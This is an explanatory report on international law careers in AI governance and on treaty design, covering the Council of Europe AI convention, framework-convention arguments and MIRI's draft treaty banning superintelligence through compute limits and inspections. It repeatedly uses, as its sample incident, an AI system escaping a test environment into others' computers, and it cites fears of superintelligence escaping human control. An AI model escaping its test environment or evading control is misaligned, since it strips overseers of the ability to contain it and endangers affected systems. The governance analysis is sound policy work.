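# International law careers and treaty design for AI governance

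## What international lawyers do on AI and where they work

International law is the set of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another. Much of it comes from written agreements, and the lawyers who draft, negotiate and interpret those agreements work mostly for governments and international organisations such as the United Nations (UN). These lawyers have recently begun to work on artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2026, governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which every country has a seat, according to a commentary carried by Singapore Law Watch. States still disagree about what an agreement on AI should contain. Some lawyers and officials want broad principles that many states can join, while others want binding limits on the most powerful systems and an international agency to police them.

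### Treaties and the terms around them

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that binds them in international law. It can have another name, such as a convention or a protocol, as long as the parties meant to bind themselves. States also endorse many declarations, recommendations and compacts that carry no legal obligation, which are known as non-binding agreements or soft law. A government that ignores one may still face political consequences.

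Signature is a state's formal endorsement of a treaty text. It usually does not oblige the state to carry out the treaty, but the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids a signatory to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to be bound. Ratification is the later act by which the signatory consents to be bound. Entry into force is when the treaty starts to bind its parties, usually after a set number of states have ratified it.

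News coverage often fails to distinguish these stages. Law360's *What New Int'l Treaty Means For Global AI Regulation* reported that the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom had signed a "legally binding" AI treaty on 5 September 2024. The treaty binds those that join it, but signing did not oblige any of the three to join. It is a framework convention from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg. A framework convention sets general duties and a forum for meetings, and leaves the details to later decisions, protocols or national law.

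### One clause, from instruction to entry into force

A minister may want foreign governments to report quickly when an AI system escapes a test environment and gets into someone else's computers, and may give the lawyers no more instruction than that.

The lawyer starts by asking whether the promise needs to be binding and who will do the reporting, which the minister has probably not considered. A declaration can be ready in months and may not need a vote in parliament, while a treaty takes longer and is harder for a later government to drop. As for reporting, a treaty binds states, but the engineers who notice the escape work for a company. A state that promises to notify others therefore needs a domestic law requiring companies to notify the government, and the lawyer has to find out whether one exists before the minister offers the promise.

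The next step is a draft, in which almost every word is a decision. One clause might read, "Each Party shall notify the other Parties of any serious AI incident within its jurisdiction no later than 72 hours after becoming aware of it." "Shall" creates a duty, which "should" would not. If the draft doesn't define "serious", each government will supply its own definition. "Becoming aware" leaves open whether the 72 hours start when the company knows or when an official does. The defence ministry will want an exception for military systems. The lawyer circulates the draft within their own government, collects the objections and rewrites it.

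In the negotiation, other delegations put square brackets around wording they object to. One proposes "shall endeavour to notify", which would only require a state to try to notify. Another adds "as appropriate", which would let a state decide whether to notify, even when it has something to hide. The lawyer explains to the head of delegation what each change would give away, looks for wording that both sides can accept, and asks the capital for new instructions if there is none. If the 72-hour limit is all that keeps a major AI power out of the treaty, the minister may settle for "without delay". That is a political choice, and the lawyer's job is to make sure the minister understands what the weaker wording gives up.

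Once the negotiators agree, the lawyers go through the whole text again in what is called the legal review. They check that "AI incident" means the same thing in article 4 as in article 11, and that the language versions match. Under the Vienna Convention, each authentic version normally has equal authority, so a loose translation of a word like "aware" could create a loophole.

After signature, the treaty goes through each state's domestic approval process. In the United Kingdom, the government lays the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days with an explanatory memorandum, and either House can object. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, though presidents conclude many international agreements by other routes. The lawyers write the papers for legislators, check that the law on company reporting is in place,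 and draft any reservation, which is a statement excluding or changing a provision's effect for their own state. The government then deposits its instrument of ratification, and the treaty enters into force once enough other states have done the same.

Questions of interpretation then arise, such as whether a particular escape counts as "serious". Few such disputes reach a court, so the adviser's opinion may be the only one a government gets. The British submission to the Council of Europe's *Organisation and Functions of the Office of the Legal Adviser* (2006) suggested that the nature of international law makes the government adviser's role "somewhat special" compared with that of a lawyer in private practice or in a company.

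### Foreign ministries

Stallard (2025), in *A day in the life*, describes the post of legal counsellor at the British mission in Geneva, which covers disarmament, human rights, health and humanitarian law. The sample day began at 8:30 with a closed meeting on protecting environmental defenders, followed by an "informal", a negotiating session on the wording of a Human Rights Council resolution. Over lunch, Stallard compared notes with American, Canadian and Australian counterparts on several talks, including those on lethal autonomous weapons, the only item that day with much connection to AI. Stallard calls the job legal diplomacy, as distinct from advice or litigation. *The Role of an International Legal Adviser to Government* (2012), an article in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, likewise treats the adviser as key to connecting governments.

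Stallard's employer, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), has legal postings in Geneva, Brussels, New York, The Hague, Washington and Strasbourg. According to an FCO vacancy notice from about 2019, before the ministry took its present name, the legal directorate had only around 70 lawyers in London and overseas. They worked on treaties, EU law, human rights law and the governance of Britain's overseas territories.

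Lawyers don't need a master's degree in international law to join the FCDO, and the ministry has run a recruitment round for those with public and commercial law backgrounds. Stallard studied at Glasgow, trained in Scottish public law, and worked on the terms of Britain's withdrawal from the EU before joining, and took a part-time master's in international law later.

The American counterpart is the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser. Its lawyers advise on every legal issue, domestic or international, that arises in the department's work (U.S. Department of State, *Office of the Legal Adviser*), and they support particular regional and subject bureaus. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Federal Position Descriptions* lists about 175 permanent attorneys and 100 support staff in about 2015, with some attorneys at missions in Geneva, The Hague, Brussels and New York. A retired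 member of the office, writing around 2020 in the Washington International Diplomatic Academy's *Why Lawyers Are Often a Diplomat's Best Friends*, recalled about 200 attorneys and more than 1,000 applicants a year for "a handful of openings". If a handful means ten, about 1% of applicants were hired.

Candidates need a law degree and membership of a US bar, and must be able to obtain a Top Secret clearance, which in practice requires US citizenship. For one specialist post, a U.S. Department of State notice required at least three years' relevant experience after admission to the bar, or four at the higher grade. A permanent appointment also required three years as a government attorney or federal law clerk. The security and suitability checks alone generally take two to six months.

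None of the three recent vacancies was for treaty work or AI. The U.S. Department of State's *Attorney Adviser International Job in Washington, DC* (2026), open for ten days in April, was for a post in employment law. A second State Department notice that month, under the same title, covered freedom of information and privacy, and a third on USAJOBS covered government ethics. Three notices are too few to show the office's overall hiring.

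The US State Department's legal office can hire law professors and practising specialists as consultants, and its own attorneys can take assignments at the National Security Council, in Congress or in international organisations, according to the American entry in the Council of Europe's database of foreign ministry legal offices. For someone who already knows AI law well, a consultancy may be more realistic than the annual hiring competition. Other foreign ministries also hire lawyers. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) was recruiting legal specialists until 1 March 2026 to negotiate, advise and litigate, some of them in a division for trade law and economic security.

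### International organisations

Lawyers in an international organisation serve the negotiation as a whole rather than one country's position. Their main employer at the UN is the Office of Legal Affairs, which advertised a senior post, *Principal Legal Officer*, in a vacancy that closed in March 2025. The post was in the division that supports the General Assembly's legal committee and the International Law Commission, an expert body that drafts and clarifies rules of international law. The officer would supervise research, help the chairs run meetings and answer delegates' questions as they arose. Applicants needed a master's degree in law, or a first degree and two extra years of experience, as well as fluent English and at least 15 years in public international law. French was desirable and a doctorate highly desirable. Nationality also matters slightly, since the office encouraged applications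 from under-represented countries, including China, Germany, Japan and the United States.

UN staff also serve the Global Dialogue and the International Scientific Panel on AI, which presented its preliminary report at the Dialogue. The staff's working conditions depend partly on the Secretary-General, who can reassign them. António Guterres is stepping down from that post after ten years, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues called the choice of his successor critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026).

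A job title with "AI governance" in it can mislead, because the work may concern an organization's own use of AI. In July 2025, the UN Office of Information and Communications Technology advertised for an *AI Governance and Policy Intern* to research AI policy and humanitarian law for rules on how the UN Secretariat uses AI. The remote internship lasted three to six months and called for proficiency in the programming language Python. Graduate students and final-year undergraduates could apply.

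The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 member countries, sets policy standards, including non-binding ones on AI. The OECD's *Digital Risk Assessment Advisor* (2025) gives legal advice on AI, but mainly on the software and services that the OECD buys for itself. The job site listed the post as entry-level, but the OECD wanted at least three years' experience. A more junior post in its legal directorate, *Junior Legal Advisor* (2024), was a 13-month contract for a lawyer with a postgraduate degree and two years' practice. The work was mostly on grants and financing agreements. Candidates had to be nationals of a member country, with excellent English or French and some knowledge of the other. They also had to be able to check that texts in the two languages were equivalent, a skill needed for the legal review of treaties.

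The Council of Europe's secretariat does the equivalent work for its AI convention, preparing drafts and supporting the committees in which states negotiate. Lawyers at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical facilities, work mainly on treaties already in force. They handle agreements on inspectors' access, advise governing boards on what a text permits, and help states write the national laws that a treaty requires. These offices are the closest existing model for legal work at a future AI agency. Dunworth's *The Legal Adviser in International Organizations* describes a tension in the job as a choice between being a technician, who serves the institution's leadership, and a guardian, who protects the law from it.

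Pay depends heavily on seniority and place.

| Post | Advertised | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of State, employment law | April 2026 | $143,913 to $197,200 a year |
| U.S. Department of State, information law | April 2026 | $102,415 to $158,322 a year |
| UK assistant legal adviser, from the FCDO's *Assistant Legal Advisers* | May 2021 | £56,000 or £65,705 a year, by grade |
| UN Office of Legal Affairs, principal legal officer | March 2025 | $226,009 to $285,201 a year (a job site's estimate) |
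| OECD, digital risk adviser | November 2025 | from €7,644.78 a month |
| OECD, junior legal adviser | October 2024 | from €5,044 a month |
| UN Office of Information and Communications Technology, intern | July 2025 | unpaid |

### Research institutes and a call to the profession

International lawyers can work on AI most directly at research institutes, because there they can work on treaties that no government has yet proposed. *Treaty-Following AI*, published by one such institute, the Institute for Law and AI, examines what happens to international law when states give AI agents work such as intelligence analysis, military decision-making or economic planning. According to the paper, even agents confined to computers could threaten strategic stability.

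Academic lawyers also try to settle what existing law requires. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, the Oxford Process, a group formed during the COVID-19 pandemic, issued several statements on how international law applies to cyber operations against hospitals, elections and infrastructure. Each statement had more than 100 signatories, and the group planned to take up AI next. The International Law Association, a learned society, has a committee on AI, which held a session called *From Fragmentation to Coherence* (ITU, 2026) in Geneva on 7 July 2026.

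Harold Koh, a member of the Oxford group, has since called on international lawyers to act on AI. Koh is a professor at Yale, and his Just Security profile records that he was the State Department's Legal Adviser from 2009 to 2013. He and Beatrice Walton, a visiting lecturer at Yale, published *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* in Just Security on 16 September 2026. Koh and Walton (2026) argued that technology leaders' own warnings about AI "demand urgent international legal efforts" to regulate it. Such a call from a former Legal Adviser is some evidence that the field's attention is turning to AI regulation, though it does not fund any posts.

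### Prospects

The case for entering this career now is that official interest in AI has risen fast, while the offices that must respond are small and staffed mostly by generalists. A scientific panel and a global dialogue were both at work by mid-2026. A lawyer who can draft a treaty clause and also understands how companies train and test AI models probably has few competitors, and could matter a good deal in an office of 70.

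The field's small size is also the main argument against entering it. The staffing figures for London and Washington cover every branch of international law, with no separate number for AI, so the number of AI treaty posts is unknown. Two of the vacancies described above mention AI, one at the UN and one at the OECD, but they mostly concern the employer's own use of it. Entry is also slow. A graduate starting in public international law today would qualify for the senior UN post in the early 2040s.

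International institutions are also losing funding and political support. The UN General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, down from $3.72 billion for 2025. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the International Law Commission. Neither decision was aimed at AI, but both reduce the opportunities for lawyers to learn treaty work.

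Stallard's advice to beginners suits these conditions: if 95% of a job is in another area of law, find the 5% that touches international law and use it as a stepping stone. In AI, that 5% could be the cross-border part of a data protection, export control or procurement job.

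## The case for broad principles first

Some lawyers who want an AI treaty would start with principles that most governments can already accept and leave the details for later. Precise limits could take years to negotiate, and these lawyers fear ending up with no treaty, or with one that only a few allies join.

### Framework conventions and protocols

The usual tool for agreeing on broad principles first is the framework convention. Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* describes it as the first of two steps. States agree on a convention that sets general duties, and later spell out those duties in protocols, which are further treaties that each state can join or refuse. They normally do this at a conference of the parties, a recurring meeting of the states that have joined the convention. Even vague general duties bind those states as soon as the convention enters into force.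 Under the alternative, which the paper calls the piecemeal approach, states write a detailed treaty on one problem and make no arrangements for further agreements.

Their political argument concerns rival blocs. On current trends, the United States and allies such as Britain, the EU, Japan and South Korea might agree on a model safety treaty drafted so that they keep their lead. Countries that felt shut out might then write their own treaty, perhaps led by China, with strong duties to share the benefits of AI. A single parent treaty could include a general promise on each subject and leave the hard bargaining to protocols. It would also guarantee its members a place in those later negotiations, which matters to a government that expects the great powers to settle the rules without it.

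Supporters of broad principles also argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules. Early in a technology's life, regulators can't foresee its effects, and by the time they can, the technology is hard to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Treaties make the problem worse because they are hard to amend. Rules written for chatbots in 2023 would fit badly with today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Detailed rules can wait for a later protocol, when there is better evidence, and governments that want stricter rules in the meantime can pass them at home.

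The wait can be long, as the dates that Villalobos and Maas collected show.

| Parent treaty, with year of entry into force | Later agreement, with year of entry into force | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1988 | Montreal Protocol, 1989 | 4 months |
| Convention on Biological Diversity, 1993 | Cartagena Protocol, 2003 | 10 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity, 1993 | Nagoya Protocol, 2014 | 21 years |
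| UN climate convention, 1994 | Kyoto Protocol, 2005 | 11 years |
| UN climate convention, 1994 | Paris Agreement, 2016 | 22 years |

Ozone is the encouraging case. A few companies made the chemicals that depleted it, and substitutes could be developed. Only a few companies train the most powerful AI models too, but no government is likely to accept a weaker model as a substitute for a stronger one. Villalobos and Maas also repeat the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's warning that states tend to choose a framework convention because they are deadlocked, and that the same deadlock then slows the protocols.

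For these reasons they favour a hybrid over a purely general treaty. It would have a wide scope, with specific duties wherever states already agree, for example on prohibiting certain highly advanced systems. States did something similar in the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which has detailed rules on transport but left liability to a protocol. The hybrid would include at least a basic system for checking compliance from the start. It would also list the protocols that states must negotiate, possibly with deadlines, and make access to markets or to AI's benefits depend on compliance.

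*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, outlines what the two steps might contain. The parent treaty would be thin, with objectives, principles and a conference of the parties. The paper suggests leaving most new institutions to the protocols so that states can agree quickly. It lists nine possible protocols, on subjects from access to AI tools to military use, and puts public safety first.

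The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to the world. Systems with negligible risk would need no international rules. Those with manageable risk would need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards. Systems in the third tier could be built and run only in a joint international laboratory, to keep companies and countries from cutting corners in a race. Nobody could build a system in the fourth tier until better safety methods had lowered its risk. Where scientists disagreed about a system, regulators would use the most cautious reasonable estimate. A political council would set the thresholds, a scientific commission would advise it, and an agency would monitor compliance.

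The top tier is a ban, so the CIGI proposal could end up about as strict as the draft treaties that would cap AI development from the start. The two camps disagree mainly about the order of the steps. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want both steps as soon as possible, and would let a small core group adopt the safety protocol first. But they leave open how to persuade states to accept such constraints and how to verify compliance, and a second step would probably stall on those questions.

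### The Council of Europe convention

Governments have tried this approach once, in the Council of Europe's framework convention, which is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A Council of Europe committee outlined possible contents in December 2021. The member governments then told a successor committee to draft a treaty, and they adopted the text on 17 May 2024. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists eleven non-member states that took part, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Mexico and Australia. The EU also negotiated, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers, but China was not involved.

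The text, which the Council of Europe (2024) publishes in its treaty series, contains seven principles:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and data protection
- reliability
- safe innovation

For most of them, each party must "adopt or maintain measures", a phrase that lets a government rely on laws it already has. The lawyer preparing ratification therefore starts by taking inventory of domestic law and drafts new legislation only to fill gaps.

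The articles on remedies are more concrete. A public benefits office might, for example, use an AI system to refuse someone's claim. If the system significantly affects human rights, the state must ensure that the office's use of it is documented, that the claimant can get enough information to contest the decision, and that the claimant can complain to a competent authority. People dealing with a chatbot should normally be told that it is not a human. However, each party decides for itself whether an effect on human rights is significant.

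Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. The measures must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Each party must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but it decides which ones.

Critics call such duties too vague to break. The drafters answer in the explanatory report that they kept the principles general so that states with different legal systems could apply them as the technology changes. That answer is reasonable for discrimination or privacy, where courts and regulators have decades of practice to draw on, but less convincing for dangerous capabilities in advanced models, where they have little. Villalobos and Maas make the related criticism that the convention pays less attention to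 the risks of advanced models and mostly repeats obligations that states already have.

Monitoring depends on the parties. Each must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private companies. The conference of the parties will decide the format. It can also recommend interpretations, which are not binding, though according to the Council of Europe report, parties are expected to take them into account in good faith. The conference has no fixed timetable for meetings, and the convention creates no inspectors or court. States are to settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice.

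Defenders can reply that Article 26 requires every party to have an independent domestic body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. A national regulator is better placed than a foreign inspector to find out whether a benefits claimant received an explanation. Domestic oversight is less suited to cross-border dangers, because a government may want to hide a risky military or commercial project from its rivals, and its own regulator is unlikely to tell them.

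The convention also lacks most of the features that would make it a hybrid. Its preamble allows for further instruments, but no article obliges anyone to negotiate one. Changing the existing text is harder still, since an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

### What the parties promise about companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) lets each party either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

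The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists three declarations under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, and they differ in what they offer a job applicant rejected by a private employer's AI system. Norway declared that it will apply the principles and obligations to private companies, so once the treaty binds Norway, a rejected applicant there should have the same kind of protection as the benefits claimant. The EU also promised to apply them, but through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that governs AI systems on the EU market. The applicant's protection there therefore depends mostly on that regulation, which the EU can amend without changing the treaty. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, which it did not name. Under the explanatory report, these may be administrative or even voluntary, so a code of conduct for employers might be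 enough.

The obvious objection is that a government can join the treaty and barely regulate its AI companies. The drafters stressed that the duty to address the risks is binding whichever option a party picks, and said they expected the lighter approaches to develop over time. The declarations are public, so other parties can question them at the conference. All of this depends on governments wanting to do more than the treaty requires. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed without making a declaration, and can wait until ratification to choose.

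### Security, defence and research

The convention does not cover national defence. The drafters took that exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's remit, so they had little choice in this forum. A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention does cover ordinary policing, as well as dual-use systems when they are used for purposes unrelated to national security.

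The research exemption matters more for advanced AI. The convention does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A minister may want other governments to report quickly when an AI system escapes from a test environment. An escape into a hospital's computers would probably bring the test back within the convention. Even then, the closest duty is in Article 25, under which parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information", including about risks that arise in research. Because Article 25 sets no deadline and requires exchange only "as appropriate", a government could stay silent for months without clearly breaching it.

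Supporters can fairly reply that governments would not have accepted the treaty without these exemptions, and that once a system becomes available, its design, development and use must all in principle comply. But the convention does very little for anyone worried mainly about what happens inside laboratories before release.

### Entry into force

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. It enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. On 23 October 2026, the Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: 15 member states, five other states and the EU. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member state, at least four more ratifications are needed, including three by member states.

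Some web pages wrongly say the convention has been in force since November 2025, six months before anyone ratified it. Even if four states had ratified it on 24 October 2026, the three-month waiting period would have run until 24 January 2027, and the convention would have entered into force on 1 February. The Council of Europe's treaty office keeps the official list, which will show any later ratifications.

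This is slow for a treaty on such a fast-moving subject. The EU signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024, and took 20 months to ratify. Almost a year of that came after June 2025, when the European Commission proposed concluding the treaty (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, although they make up more than half of the Council of Europe's membership. The three ratifications will therefore probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

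Defenders can point out that support is still growing. Ten parties signed on the first day, and the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026. The treaty also needs only five ratifications to enter into force, which a few small states could provide. But a treaty in force among the EU and four small states would not bind the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

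The convention is also less open than the case for broad principles requires. Only Council of Europe member states, the EU and other states that took part in the negotiations can sign. Any other country must wait until the treaty is in force and then be invited with the consent of every existing party. Villalobos and Maas note that India has declined to join the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime partly because it had no say in the drafting. China may well take the same view of the AI convention.

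### Agreements without a treaty

Non-binding agreements do not require ratification and can bring in governments that would refuse a treaty. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, along with 26 other countries and the EU.

Such texts can also make binding ones easier to negotiate. The OECD adopted its recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised its definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023. The Council of Europe negotiators took their definition from the revised version and adopted their treaty about six months later. Definitions can take a lot of negotiating time, and the OECD had already worked this one out.

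The UN has begun with shared evidence. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the 40-member International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel assesses research but does not prescribe policy. Climate diplomacy offers some support for starting this way, since governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 and agreed the climate convention four years later. But the General Assembly limited both AI bodies to non-military matters, so they share one of the largest gaps in the Council of Europe convention.

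Talks between two governments can address that gap. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks included this. An incident channel between the two leading AI powers could still do more for the minister's purpose than Article 25 if both sides use it.

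Britain wants something wider. In an announcement on 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government said it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The G20 is a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and India. The compact would have four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
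- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement did not mention a treaty. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

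"Quick to report" currently has no specific deadline. One model could be Britain's planned cyber security law, mentioned in the same announcement, which would require companies in essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If several G20 governments wrote similar deadlines for AI incidents into their own laws, a later treaty could adopt a rule that companies already followed. The risk is that governments endorse the compact and then feel they have done enough.

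Existing international law already applies to AI, which is another argument for patience. The Council of Europe drafters said they meant to help states carry out their existing human rights obligations, not to create new ones, and that international law still covers the defence activities their treaty leaves out. Villalobos and Maas also point to customary law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as binding. Its no-harm principle requires states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory do not seriously damage other states. If an AI agent running in one country disabled hospitals in another, the injured state could already claim that the first had failed to take such care.

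Its lawyers would then have to show what reasonable care required, and states have no agreed standard for training or testing advanced AI safely. A widely endorsed compact would help them, because even a non-binding standard is evidence of what a careful government does. But they could bring the claim only after the damage, so existing law offers little protection against a catastrophe.

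## The case for binding limits and an international agency

Supporters of binding limits want to prevent anyone from building the most dangerous AI systems and doubt that general principles can do it. They worry mainly about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at every intellectual task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything.

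A developer who shares this fear still has a reason to continue if its rivals will. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A general duty to make AI reliable, like the one in the Council of Europe convention, doesn't weaken the reason to continue, because it doesn't let a government check what its rivals' laboratories are doing. A numerical limit with inspections might weaken it, since a government that can check that others have stopped risks less by stopping too.

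Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The case for restraint depends on the claim in their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that states can limit the development and deployment of advanced AI in ways that allow for verification, reporting and independent audits.

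A permanent agency also addresses the complaint that detailed rules go out of date and treaties are hard to amend, because the treaty can set the aim and let the agency adjust the numbers in the rules.

### What "an IAEA for AI" means

The IAEA dates from 1957, but its best-known work comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. Under the NPT's bargain, five states keep their nuclear weapons and promise to pursue disarmament. The others promise never to acquire any and let inspectors into their civil nuclear sites, and in return they get access to nuclear technology for peaceful uses.

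All IAEA members sit in a General Conference, which approves the budget. A 35-seat Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions, and a Secretariat under a Director General employs the inspectors. Each state signs a safeguards agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors check the declaration. If the Board finds a breach, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, since the agency itself has little power to punish states.

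People who call for "an IAEA for AI" copy different parts of the nuclear system. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that national regulators assess and approve AI projects according to how much computing power the projects use. An international agency, backed by an agreement on chips modelled on the NPT, would harmonise and monitor the regulators' work.

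Scher and colleagues would copy the NPT's exchange of inspections for peaceful use, but not its exemption for the five nuclear powers. Their limits would apply to the United States and China as much as to anyone else. In that respect the plan is closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for every party. Unlike the NPT, which could assign inspections to an existing agency, an AI treaty would have to create one.

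### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to escape human control. Their paper outlines the agreement. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out a version in fifteen articles on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders. Its drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law" and call their numbers guesses.

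Article I forbids the parties to develop superintelligence or to permit activities that materially advance towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition. The treaty therefore presumes that anyone who trains AI above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector has to prove the size of a training run but not its purpose.

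Article III creates the agency. Every party has a vote in its conference. A 15-seat executive council has five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for elected states, and no member has a veto. The paper describes a different council, which starts with only the United States and China and can admit others. Two members could agree faster, but other governments would have less reason to accept their decisions. Both versions depend on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and isn't in the UN. The annotated draft suggests copying the IAEA's existing arrangement for inspecting Taiwan's nuclear sites, which relies on an agreement that includes the United States.

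In an emergency, the agency's Director-General could change a compute threshold immediately, and few international officials have that much power over what private companies may do. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the council approved it.

Article IV sets the thresholds, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
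| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, including the code; the agency can monitor, refuse or pause the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. They would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Some existing models are already over the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the limit. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one of that size without an exemption, which the council could grant by a two-thirds vote, for example for medical technology.

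The middle band has a drafting problem. A developer can go ahead if the agency doesn't respond to its report within 30 days, but the agency can extend that period as often as it likes, subject to appeal. In practice, developers would need the agency's approval.

Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party must move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility. The owners can keep their chips and use them remotely. The agency follows new chips from the factory to the data centre and monitors how their owners use them. If it can't tell what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the treaty. The draft thus adapts the nuclear bargain by offering access to chips in return for accepting inspection.

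Limits on chips and training wouldn't be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after two years what now takes 9 × 10²⁴. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and alternatives to machine learning, and the agency decides which projects to ban and which only to monitor. Article IX requires each party to punish violations, and lets the agency interview researchers and keep track of where they work. A lawyer advising a democratic government would expect a challenge on free speech grounds. According to the annotated draft, American courts never settled whether similar secrecy rules for nuclear research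 were constitutional.

Articles X and XI cover intelligence, whistleblowers, disputes and inspections of suspected sites. A party accused of a breach has five days to explain itself, and the council can then call for sanctions. Article XIII lets the agency test the models that parties are still allowed to train, to check whether the thresholds are still safe.

Article XII is the most controversial. It lets any party take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, where there is credible evidence that someone inside or outside the treaty is building superintelligence. The drafters appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that right applies to an armed attack, and training a model is not one on any ordinary reading. Article XII also couldn't make a strike on a state outside the treaty lawful, because the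 Charter prevails over other treaties and that state wouldn't have consented to this one. The Security Council could authorise a strike, but any of its five permanent members could veto that.

Article XIV requires every party to accept any change to the treaty's main text, a stricter rule than the NPT's. Article XV allows a party to leave with 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Before leaving, it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it remains exposed to Protective Actions afterwards. A government that expected to want its chips back would probably not join.

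The draft lacks two provisions that a treaty lawyer would look for early. It does not set the number of ratifications needed for entry into force or name states that must be among them, although a halt that began without China or the United States would be pointless. It also contains no general duty to report an AI system's escape from a test environment, so the minister who wanted fast incident reports would still need another agreement.

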